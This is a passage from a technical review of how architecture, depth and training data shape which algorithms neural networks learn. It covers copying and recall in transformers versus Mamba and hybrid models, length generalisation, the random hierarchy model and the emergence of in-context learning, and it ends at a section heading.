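Reliable copying of 300 random letters takes about 1,410 bits of memory. A two-layer transformer can copy a string even if the model's size grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. It finds the last n tokens it wrote in the original string and outputs the token that followed them. This fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the original. For a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D, the probability of that is below L²/D^n, or 0.8% for 300 letters, a 26-letter alphabet and n = 5.

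The limit is far too high to explain what happens in practice. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a thousand 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet when they trained networks with about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When Mamba was trained on strings of at most 50 tokens, its accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer. A transformer whose position encoding was designed for this kind of lookup remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

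They also planted repeated runs of tokens in the strings to test whether the transformer really performs the lookup. Accuracy held for runs of up to four tokens and fell for runs of five or more, as expected if the lookup is based on about five tokens.

The gap also appears in language models trained on ordinary text. When the prompt contained a phone book of at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general.

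### The same recall task inside different architectures

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two kinds of network solve a task, as well as their scores on it. Each network read a list of 32 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and had to answer with that key's value. In a shorter example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

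To locate the computation, they replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, which made the network's answer wrong. They then restored the original numbers at a single position between the two layers. If restoring them at the value (3) corrects the answer, the network has already recorded the key there, as an induction head requires. If restoring them at the final C corrects it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest networks.

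| Architecture | Intact | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 30% |

The Based architecture has no softmax attention but still learns the two-layer induction method. It alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few tokens before it in a fixed pattern. The convolution replaces the previous-token head, and linear attention does the lookup.

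Mamba also has a short convolution in each layer. By intervening on it, Arora and colleagues found that the first layer's convolution usually moves information about a key past its value to the next key in the list, and the fixed-size memory then retrieves it. They count this as induction too, because it first associates the key with its value and then retrieves the pair. But it is at least a distinct variant by the rule that algorithms differ when their intermediate results differ. Mamba failed the task when they shortened the convolution from four tokens to one, which stopped it from mixing tokens, but succeeded with two.

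In a second task, keys and values were related through a sentence-like tree and didn't have to be next to each other. Mamba learned this task without convolutions, using the same two-layer method as a transformer. At the largest width, it gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based did. Removing the convolutions made the first task unlearnable for Mamba, but on the second it led Mamba to learn a different algorithm that worked almost as well.

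### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

State-space models can solve this kind of recall in principle. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that when they are combined with feed-forward layers, the number of weights they need grows very slowly with vocabulary size.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such a memory holds when a network trains directly on recall. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a linear-attention layer whose memory holds S numbers recalled about S/32 pairs, and the number of weights made little difference. From similar measurements with a larger vocabulary, they predicted that one layer with as much memory as a layer of their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. Two types of single-layer network then recalled 3,442 and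 3,018 pairs out of 4,096.

Their language models, which had about 340 million weights and were trained on web text, used little of this capacity. When a passage of 2,048 tokens appeared twice, a transformer correctly predicted 95.4% of the tokens in the repetition. DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, predicted 56%, but it could guess about half of the tokens without having seen the passage before. Additional training on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% on passages twice as long, with the same memory, but it became much worse at predicting text it had not seen.

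Recall does little to improve prediction on ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair that has already occurred in the same text. When they repeated some sentences in the training data and put more weight on tokens that a long context helps to predict, all four of their linear-attention models caught up with the ordinary transformer on long-distance recall but became slightly worse at general prediction.

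A small memory is also not the main obstacle when a model sees the question before the text. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion weights a name to look up, followed by a phone book, so the models needed to store only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Writing "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

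Mamba has gates that control how strongly each token enters the memory. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for about ten tokens from a run with the extra word into a run without it, and accuracy rose nearly to the level of the run with the word, so the gates were evidently capable of the task. But the information that an entry is relevant took nearly ten layers to build up, and the gates reflected it only several layers later, too late for many of the layers that should have stored the number. Jelassi and colleagues trained smaller networks specifically on a task in which the key comes first, and these networks solved it perfectly, even on longer inputs. This also suggests that the weakness comes from what these models learn in general training.

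### What hybrid models change

Hybrid models place a few softmax-attention layers among many layers with a fixed-size memory. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied what each kind of layer does. They gave several hybrids a dictionary of eight key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they cut the network off after each layer in turn and read out an answer. The answers were no better than chance until the network included layer 19, which has softmax attention.

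The linear-attention layers just before softmax attention build the query it uses to find an entry. Zeng and colleagues took the output of these layers at the final position from a prompt about another key and inserted it into the original run. The model then gave the other key's value in 97 to 99% of cases, although the prompt was still about the original key. The corresponding layers of Qwen3.5 could even replace those of Granite-4.0, a hybrid with a different type of fixed-size memory, and restore its accuracy to over 90% without changing either model's weights.

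*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division on two-step questions. For example, a model is told that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. In all twelve models tested, an attention layer turned the intermediate result, Alice, into the answer. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion on one task, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

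In some hybrids, the recurrent layers also retrieve facts from their own memory. When Kale and colleagues changed the fact stored in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the odds of the answer matching the new fact rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

Adding attention does not give every model good recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the best hybrids with gated memories beat an ordinary transformer on recall by 2 to 5 percentage points, while hybrids built on RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, stayed near zero.

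### In-context learning without attention

Networks without attention can also learn from examples in the input. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave networks a list of pairs (x, y) related by y = x · β plus noise, followed by a new x. Each input had its own β, so the network had to infer β from the examples. With enough computation, both plain MLPs and transformers came close to the lowest possible error, though transformers had a modest advantage when computation was scarce.

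The length of the list made a larger difference. The plain MLP learned nothing from the examples when there were more than 26 of them, while transformers stayed near the optimum. MLP-Mixers, which apply one MLP across positions and another across the features of each position, also coped with long lists, so softmax attention isn't the only remedy. The plain MLPs also needed somewhat more varied training tasks before they switched from memorising the relationships seen in training to inferring new ones. (A later section covers these data conditions.)

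The plain MLPs matched transformers on in-context classification, even on longer lists, and did better with less computation on tests of relational reasoning, such as finding the odd one out. Tong and Pehlevan report mixed earlier results for recurrent networks. LSTMs failed to learn one classification task under conditions where a transformer succeeded, but they did learn in context on an artificial language.

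*Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that MLPs with trainable activation functions can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query, and concludes that the advantage of transformers must come from the data or optimisation they need. Neither this proof nor Tong and Pehlevan's comparison identifies the steps a trained MLP uses, and an MLP could match a transformer's error with a very different algorithm.

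### Short programs and longer inputs

If attention makes certain operations easy, transformers should most readily learn general methods for tasks that need only a few of those operations. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used this idea to predict how transformers would handle inputs longer than any in training.

They used a programming language called RASP, whose instructions correspond to what a transformer can do. A program can apply a function at each position, or select earlier positions by comparing keys with a query and average their values. It can't contain loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a restricted version meant to include only operations that are easy to learn. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

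- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program for it exists.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

In the counting task, a network given 2 and 5 has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this by finding the two given numbers and the last number written, adding one to the last number, and stopping when it reaches the upper limit. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a transformer counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

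Transformers trained on parity in its usual form fail on longer problems. The running count from the first section would need a loop, and Zhou and colleagues found no short program without one. Transformers handled longer problems only after the researchers changed the input format and had the network write down intermediate steps. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that some transformers compute parity at every length, so the obstacle here is learning the method.

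The conjecture has two weak points. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that trained weights resemble the program. Some evidence suggested that their counting networks follow the program, but they left a full investigation to others.

C-RASP, a formal successor, addresses the vagueness about programs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) defines a C-RASP program as a finite series of permitted operations, each of which produces a true-or-false value or a count at every position. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on every task with such a program. It also proves that C-RASP programs without information about positions can't determine whether a string of identical letters has even length. They therefore can't compute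 parity either, since a string of ones has parity 0 exactly when its length is even.

The regular languages are a large family of simple pattern-recognition tasks. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a C-RASP program exists for a given regular language. In its experiments, transformers handled much longer inputs on the tasks with a program, but their accuracy collapsed on the tasks without one.

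These guarantees concern an idealised learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converges to one algorithm. The guarantees don't include a sufficient training length, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general procedure can calculate one for C-RASP, even for programs with two layers. They found a bound for transformers with fixed numerical precision, which can express fewer tasks, but the required length can grow exponentially. The theory is therefore a good guide to which tasks transformers generalise on, but little help in choosing a training set.

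### Cheaper, not compulsory

Architecture rules out an algorithm only in extreme cases. A model with fixed-size memory can't copy arbitrarily long random strings, and a standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head. In other cases, most of the evidence fits the view that attention makes one algorithm easier to learn than the alternatives. Mamba can learn induction but needs other components or more examples, and linear-attention models can recall thousands of pairs but seldom learn to do so from ordinary text.

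If transformers learn induction heads because they are easy to learn, an easier way to copy should replace them even when attention is present. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides a test with transformers that have an additional built-in component for copying from the context. With 1.7 billion weights, these models copied random sequences almost perfectly, while ordinary transformers got worse as the distance to the original grew. Yet the models with the copying component contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

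An architecture can change which algorithm a network learns just by making some algorithms easier to learn than others. Whittington and Dorrell cite work on remembering arbitrary sequences, in which plain recurrent networks learned to hold items in separate slots of their activity, while recurrent networks with an external memory learned to track their position in the sequence.

However, trained networks don't always use the computations that attention makes possible. In modular addition, even networks with trainable attention seem to rely mostly on the pizza algorithm rather than the clock algorithm.

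## What stacking layers makes possible

An induction head takes two layers because the second layer depends on a result from the first. In deep networks generally, each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so a network can compute an intermediate result once and use it in many later steps. More layers could make an algorithm expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights carries it out. They could also make it learnable from a realistic number of examples, or make it the algorithm that training produces. These are separate claims, since an algorithm can be expressible but practically impossible to learn, and a network may learn something else even when it could have learned that algorithm.

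### Detectors made of detectors

The best-known example of composition comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed the weights leading into a neuron that responds to cars. It receives input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. Windows raise the car neuron's value when they appear near the top of its field of view, and wheels raise it when they appear near the bottom, so the parts have to be in roughly the right places.

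The network also reuses its parts. Its curve detectors combine simpler detectors for curves and lines, and later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes all use these curve detectors. A follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), tested this account by building a network with hand-set weights. The hand-set curve neurons responded much like the learned ones over a range of curve sizes and orientations, which would be unlikely if the researchers had misread the learned weights.

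Other neurons are harder to interpret. In the layer after the car detector, the car signal spreads over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has neurons. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could represent 25 connections. The evidence that other networks contain the same circuits was anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve detectors in four architectures but hadn't compared whole circuits. *Certified Circuits* later found that the circuit researchers extract for a concept can depend on which example images they use.

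The car circuit is good evidence that a trained deep network composes features. But without a comparison to a shallower network, it can't show what the depth was needed for.

### A function that needs depth

Mathematicians can make that comparison exactly for some functions. Take the following combination of two ReLU neurons, for x between 0 and 1:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

The output of this pair of neurons rises from 0, reaches 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0, forming one triangular peak. If a second copy of the pair takes the first copy's output as its input, the result has two peaks, because the first output passes through every value between 0 and 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. After k layers, the output has 2^(k−1) peaks, made of 2^k straight segments, and the network has only 2k neurons.

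A network with one hidden layer adds up its neurons' outputs directly. Each ReLU neuron contributes at most one bend, so n neurons give at most n + 1 segments. Matching the deep network's 2^k segments therefore takes at least 2^k − 1 neurons.

| Layers in the deep network | Peaks | Neurons, deep | Neurons, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | at least 7 |
| 10 | 512 | 20 | at least 1,023 |
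| 20 | 524,288 | 40 | at least 1,048,575 |

Matus Telgarsky proved a more general version in 2016, which separates networks with about k³ layers from networks with about k. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that the theorem is only about approximation and relies on extreme oscillations. It doesn't show that training would find the right weights, and one reason to doubt that it would is that ReLU networks tend to learn slowly varying functions.

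### Fixed depth and written steps

A transformer applies the same number of layers to every input. If each step in a chain needs its own layer to use the previous result, a ten-layer transformer can't carry out 1,000 steps in a single pass. Wider layers and longer inputs only add work that happens in parallel.

Suppose the input is a list of permutations of five items, and the task is to find the effect of applying them all in order. Combining neighbours in pairs halves the list each round, so 1,024 permutations take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. A transformer's depth is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the transformer can carry out. Parity avoids this problem because the order of the bits doesn't matter, and attention can count the ones by averaging over all positions at once.

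*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a formal version of this limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length, where the gates can count their inputs. If a standard conjecture is true, the permutation task isn't in this class.

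Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. The model can write down the combined permutation so far, read it back and combine it with the next one on the list. For 1,024 permutations, it has to write 1,023 results, and computing each one is only slightly harder than combining two permutations, which small networks already learn to do. With no cap on the number of written steps, a transformer can in principle run any computer program.

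Written steps can also make a task learnable. Gaitonde and colleagues cite work on noisy versions of parity, which researchers believe are infeasible to learn from inputs and answers alone. Some models can learn them if the training examples include short written solutions, probably because each intermediate result then provides its own training signal.

A third benefit is memory, which Gaitonde and colleagues study with an artificial language. Each text is generated by a tree that starts from a coloured root and branches into several children at each level. Every child gets a random colour different from its parent's, and only the bottom row appears as text. With three colours, siblings coloured 1, 1, 2 and 1 must have a parent coloured 3. If the siblings include all three colours, no parent is possible and the text is invalid. They proved that, when each node has enough children, a model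 that sees only a short stretch of earlier text almost certainly produces an invalid sequence. Without written notes, the model needs a context that grows in proportion to the length of the text. If it notes the hidden colours above its current position, it needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the length. In a text of 4,096 tokens with four children per node, there are six levels of hidden colours to track. Trained transformers behaved as the theory predicted both with and without the notes.

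### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of classification tasks, called the random hierarchy model, to study when depth helps learning. Each class label can turn into any of m groups of s symbols, each of those symbols can turn into any of m groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of d = s^L symbols and must predict the class. The rules are chosen at random, except that two different symbols never produce the same group.

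For example, with two symbols per group, two rules per symbol and two levels, some of the rules might be:

- A → p q, or r p
- p → 1 2, or 3 3
- q → 2 2, or 1 3

The input 1 2 1 3 belongs to class A because "1 2" comes from p, "1 3" comes from q, and A produces p followed by q. The input 3 3 1 3 also belongs to A, since "3 3" comes from p too. Cagnetta and colleagues call groups that come from the same symbol, such as "1 2" and "3 3", synonyms. A network that recognises synonyms can replace each pair with one symbol, which halves the length of the input, and then do the same at the next level.

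They trained convolutional networks and MLPs with more layers than the hierarchy has levels. For n classes, the number of examples these networks needed was about

P ≈ n × m^L

whereas a network with one hidden layer needed a substantial share of all the inputs the rules can generate. Their total number is n × m^((d−1)/(s−1)). The table gives both numbers for eight classes, eight rules per symbol, eight symbols per level and groups of two.

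| Levels | Input length | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Each new level multiplies the number of training examples the deep network needs by eight, but it squares the number of possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues measured shallow networks only at two levels, so the numbers of examples given for shallow networks at three and four levels are extrapolations.

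The formula for deep networks can be derived by counting how often each pair occurs in each class. Within a class, synonyms occur equally often, while pairs with different parents usually differ in frequency because the rules are random. A learner can therefore group synonyms once the training set is large enough for these differences to be detectable above sampling noise. In the three-level case, 8³ = 512 sequences of rule choices lead from a class to the pair at a given position. There are 64 possible pairs, so about eight sequences produce each one, with random variation of about √8, or 35%. In a training set of P examples, each combination of a class and a pair occurs about P/512 times, with relative sampling noise of 1/√(P/512). This noise falls to 35% when P is 4,096, as the formula predicts.

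Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether the networks group synonyms. They swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the hidden values changed. The hidden layers stopped responding to the swaps at about the training-set size where test error fell. Layers from l + 1 onward were insensitive to swaps at level l, so the layers follow the levels of the hierarchy.

Depth makes hierarchical tasks learnable when small parts of the input carry some information about the answer and training can use that information to change the hidden layers. When the researchers chose rules that made every group equally common in every class, deep networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the simplest such rule. Deep networks also lost their advantage in the "lazy" regime, where the hidden layers barely change during training and learn no new features.

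### Later versions of the model

Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with L layers, arranged to match the groups in the data and trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, learns the task from roughly m^L examples. The lowest layer can learn before the layers above it have learned anything because even the smallest groups are correlated with the class label. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples.

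Architecture also affects how fast networks learn the hierarchy. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, changed the task to predicting the last symbol. To use one more level of the hierarchy, transformers needed about m² times as many examples, where m is the number of rules per symbol, while convolutional networks needed only about m times as many. With four rules per symbol, those factors are 16 and 4. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a rule it learns in one place works everywhere. Without this weight sharing, but with the local connections kept, the later stages of learning followed the transformer's slower scaling. Switching the transformer's optimiser from SGD to Adam sped up learning by a constant factor but didn't change how the number of examples needed grew from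 level to level.

In both versions, the groups always have the same size, so where each one begins is fixed in advance. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, allowed groups of two or three symbols, which makes the boundaries ambiguous. The task was again to name the class at the top, and they compared a transformer, a convolutional network and a network built like a parser, with separate filters for pairs and triples. The number of examples needed grew with vocabulary size in the same way for all three, but with three levels the parser-like network needed far fewer than the transformer, with the convolutional network in between. Parley and colleagues conjecture that the main requirement for this growth rate is at least as many layers as the hierarchy has levels. A better-matched architecture then reduces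 the number of examples by a constant factor.

### Algorithmic alignment

Depth is one way for an architecture to match a task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, proposed a more general measure, algorithmic alignment. They treat a network as a set of n modules, such as small MLPs, wired together in a fixed pattern. The network aligns well with an algorithm if each module only has to learn a simple step. If C is the number of examples needed to learn the hardest step, the network aligns with the algorithm at a level M whenever

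n × C ≤ M

and a smaller M means better alignment.

Their main example is finding the cheapest route through a network of roads. Suppose a road from A to C costs 9, one from A to B costs 2 and one from B to C costs 3. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps the cheapest known cost from A to each town and updates it in rounds:

new cost of a town = the smallest value of (cost of a neighbour + cost of the road from it)

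After one round, the shortest known distance is 2 to B and 9 to C. In the second round, the route through B lowers the distance to C to 5. A graph neural network also works in rounds, with each node repeatedly combining information from the other nodes. Each layer can carry out one round, so the network's modules need to learn only the update, whereas a single large MLP would have to learn the whole loop.

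An MLP can represent every function that the graph network can, but Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers an upper bound on the number of examples needed. When the task is to sum the squared differences between all pairs of objects, the MLP's bound is larger by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects, because the graph network can learn the squared difference once and apply it to every pair. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another with the correct intermediate results as labels, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

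The experiments used ordinary training and showed the same pattern. All the networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but on tasks like the route problem, only graph networks with enough rounds generalised. On subset sum, which asks whether some numbers in a set add up to zero, even graph networks failed to generalise, while a network designed around exhaustive search succeeded.

These results support the claim that matching modules make a task easier to learn, but test accuracy can't show that a network learned Bellman–Ford. The graph networks in these experiments add up incoming information, whereas Bellman–Ford takes the smallest value, so a successful network may well have used different steps.

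### Which algorithm the layers end up running

There are proofs that depth makes some algorithms expressible. There is also good evidence that it makes hierarchical tasks learnable, at least when the data contain useful local correlations. The evidence that depth determines which algorithm a network learns is much weaker.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) tested how a transformer's layers divide the work of predicting the last symbol of a sentence with three hidden levels. Parley used simple classifiers, called probes, to test whether the hidden symbols and the answer could be read from the network's internal values at several depths. When every sentence had the same tree, a three-layer transformer used one layer per level, and its prediction improved step by step. When the trees varied, transformers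 with six and twelve layers first built up the hidden symbols, which the probes could read by about the middle of the network. The remaining layers refined the prediction.

This resembles the inside-outside algorithm, a standard method for parsing ambiguous sentences. Its inside pass works upwards to find the symbols that could have produced each stretch of text, and its outside pass then works downwards to rule out those that don't fit the rest of the sentence. Varying the trees thus seems to have changed the algorithm, but the networks compared also differed in depth. In addition, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites a more compact solution that trained transformers can also find, in which the downward pass uses only the last layer.

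Three-layer transformers never reached the best possible prediction on varying trees, even after Parley widened them and trained them for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. The failed runs can't show whether no three-layer solution exists or training doesn't find one.

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) notes that comparatively little work has examined whether a network's intermediate computation follows the algorithm it was meant to learn. *Mind The Gap* (2025) makes this check possible for graph networks by setting their weights directly so that they run a known algorithm, such as Bellman–Ford. Researchers can then compare trained networks with these hand-set ones. The paper treats the difference between what a network can express and what it learns in training as a basic problem for the field.

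Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, explain why the architecture alone can't determine which algorithm a network learns. An architecture may have the same structure as an algorithm, but it keeps that structure whatever its weights are, even if they are random. For example, a graph network passes information between nodes whether or not it computes shortest paths. Even a network whose initial weights implement a known algorithm may lose that algorithm in ordinary training.

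One proposal for classifying textures is to start from weights that carry out an explicit procedure. The network filters the image with small waves of different sizes and directions, discards the signs, repeats this and averages the results. Training can then move the weights only a limited distance from where they started. For networks that are stable under small changes to their weights, a bound on the gap between training and test error provably grows in proportion to that distance. The trained network is also expected to keep roughly its original interpretation. That is plausible for small distances, but distance is an imperfect guide to the algorithm, because the weights of a linear network can change a great deal without changing its output.

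Depth alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. Perhaps the clearest evidence is the pair of skull-drawing networks from Kumar and colleagues, which had the same layers but produced the picture in different ways. Training data can also determine whether a transformer uses an algorithm that its depth allows, as an experiment on graph connectivity in the next section shows.

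## How training data selects between algorithms

Changing only the training examples may change which of two possible algorithms a network learns. In the best-studied case, a language model is given a few worked examples in its prompt. It can either recall a rule that it stored in its weights during training or infer the rule from the examples, which is called in-context learning. Either strategy can lower the training loss, so you can't tell from a low loss which one a model uses.

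### Bursty and skewed data

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth that the network had to label. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth image's class also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy the label from earlier in the sequence.

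The researchers tested for each strategy separately. To test for in-context learning, they took two classes the network had never seen, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, and put four examples of each in the sequence. To test for memorised labels, they left the final image's class out of the first eight images.

A larger share of bursty training sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did replacing a single fixed image per class with drawings by 20 people. The last result surprised the researchers because varied drawings make the classes harder to recognise, but they evidently made memorising even harder.

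When all classes were equally common, no network was good at both memorising classes and learning new ones in context. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the class at rank x proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, the networks memorised the ten most common classes and could also learn new ones in context. With 12,800 classes, those ten account for about 29% of all draws, while thousands of rare classes still make in-context learning useful. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly the same skew. The best value of α may differ in other training setups.

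The effect of the number of classes doesn't depend on scale or hardware. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes the same switch in a one-layer transformer built from transistors, which tended to memorise with 10 classes and learn in context with 100.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a regression problem because the best version of each strategy then has an exact formula. Tong and Pehlevan later gave the same kind of problem to MLPs. Each sequence contained up to 16 pairs of x and y, with y = w · x plus noise, and the network predicted each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Both x and w were lists of eight numbers, and each w was one task. The training data used only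 M different tasks, but every sequence had new x's and new noise.

For the M training tasks, the best strategy is to average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. This is recall, since the answer is always a mixture of known tasks. For tasks drawn afresh from the same bell curve, the best strategy is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a linear formula:

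ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where each row of X is one of the x's. Suppose x and w are single numbers and the only training tasks are w = 2 and w = −1. After two noiseless examples, the strategies make these predictions for x = 3:

| Task | Examples | Recall | Ridge regression | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, a training task | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6.00 | 5.71 | 6 |
| w = 1, a new task | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 6.00 | 2.86 | 3 |

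Recall is slightly better on the training task but useless on the new one. Training uses only the M known tasks, so recall has the lowest possible training loss however large M is.

With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like recall. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To find a threshold, the researchers added training sequences without adding tasks. With fewer than about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra sequences pushed the network towards recall. With 2¹⁵ or more, they pushed it towards ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

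The threshold also depended on the learner. For a smaller transformer it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and a penalty on large weights lowered it. Training the smaller transformer four times as long didn't move its threshold, so Raventós and colleagues argued that the switch wasn't due only to too little training.

### Two circuits in a race

Networks below the threshold often approached ridge regression early in training and later switched to recall. Chan and colleagues had also seen some networks lose in-context learning as training continued. Several later studies tried to explain why this happened.

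Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the steps inside networks trained on sequences from K Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Some two-layer transformers learned a form of induction head that averages over the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Others learned to identify which chain produced the sequence. In those networks, the second attention layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs of symbols into a summary, which the final MLP uses to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities.

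When the researchers copied the summary from a sequence generated by chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted the next symbol with B's probabilities. This is the swap test from the first section, and the result is good evidence that changing the number of chains changes the algorithm as well as the predictions.

The switch from memorising to the induction circuit came at about 94 chains. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but the induction circuit takes about the same time to form for any number. Whichever circuit improves the predictions first then receives most of the further training. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into two groups, one of which did not form the induction circuit within 50,000 steps.

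Gibson and colleagues confirmed that the induction circuit and memorisation compete on speed. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the formation of the induction circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain.

Above 94 chains, the induction circuit formed first but could later be replaced by memorisation, which has a lower training loss. The delay before memorisation grew with the number of chains, and the researchers extrapolated that it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. They attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that retrieves the probabilities lowered the corresponding limit by a factor of ten. The 7,000 figure is uncertain because no finite training run can show that a network will never memorise.

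### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted when the change occurs without looking at the weights. In their model, a network's outputs are a mixture of the two strategies, and the odds of recall against the generalising strategy after N training steps are given by

log odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

ΔL is the amount by which recall has the lower loss on the training tasks. C is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. Recall needs a list of all the training tasks, so C grows as tasks are added. (This α is unrelated to the one for class frequencies.) Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Recall takes over when the two terms are equal:

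N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling C makes the change come four times later. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three numbers, including γ and α, to 11 training runs. They could then closely predict transformers' outputs on three kinds of task, including for combinations of training time and number of tasks that they hadn't used in the fit.

They dispute Raventós and colleagues' 2023 finding that transformers trained on many tasks move steadily away from recall. Their own transformers drifted slowly towards it. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because with enough tasks the two strategies give almost the same predictions, so ΔL approaches zero and N* can exceed the length of any feasible training run.

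### Changing the tasks without adding any

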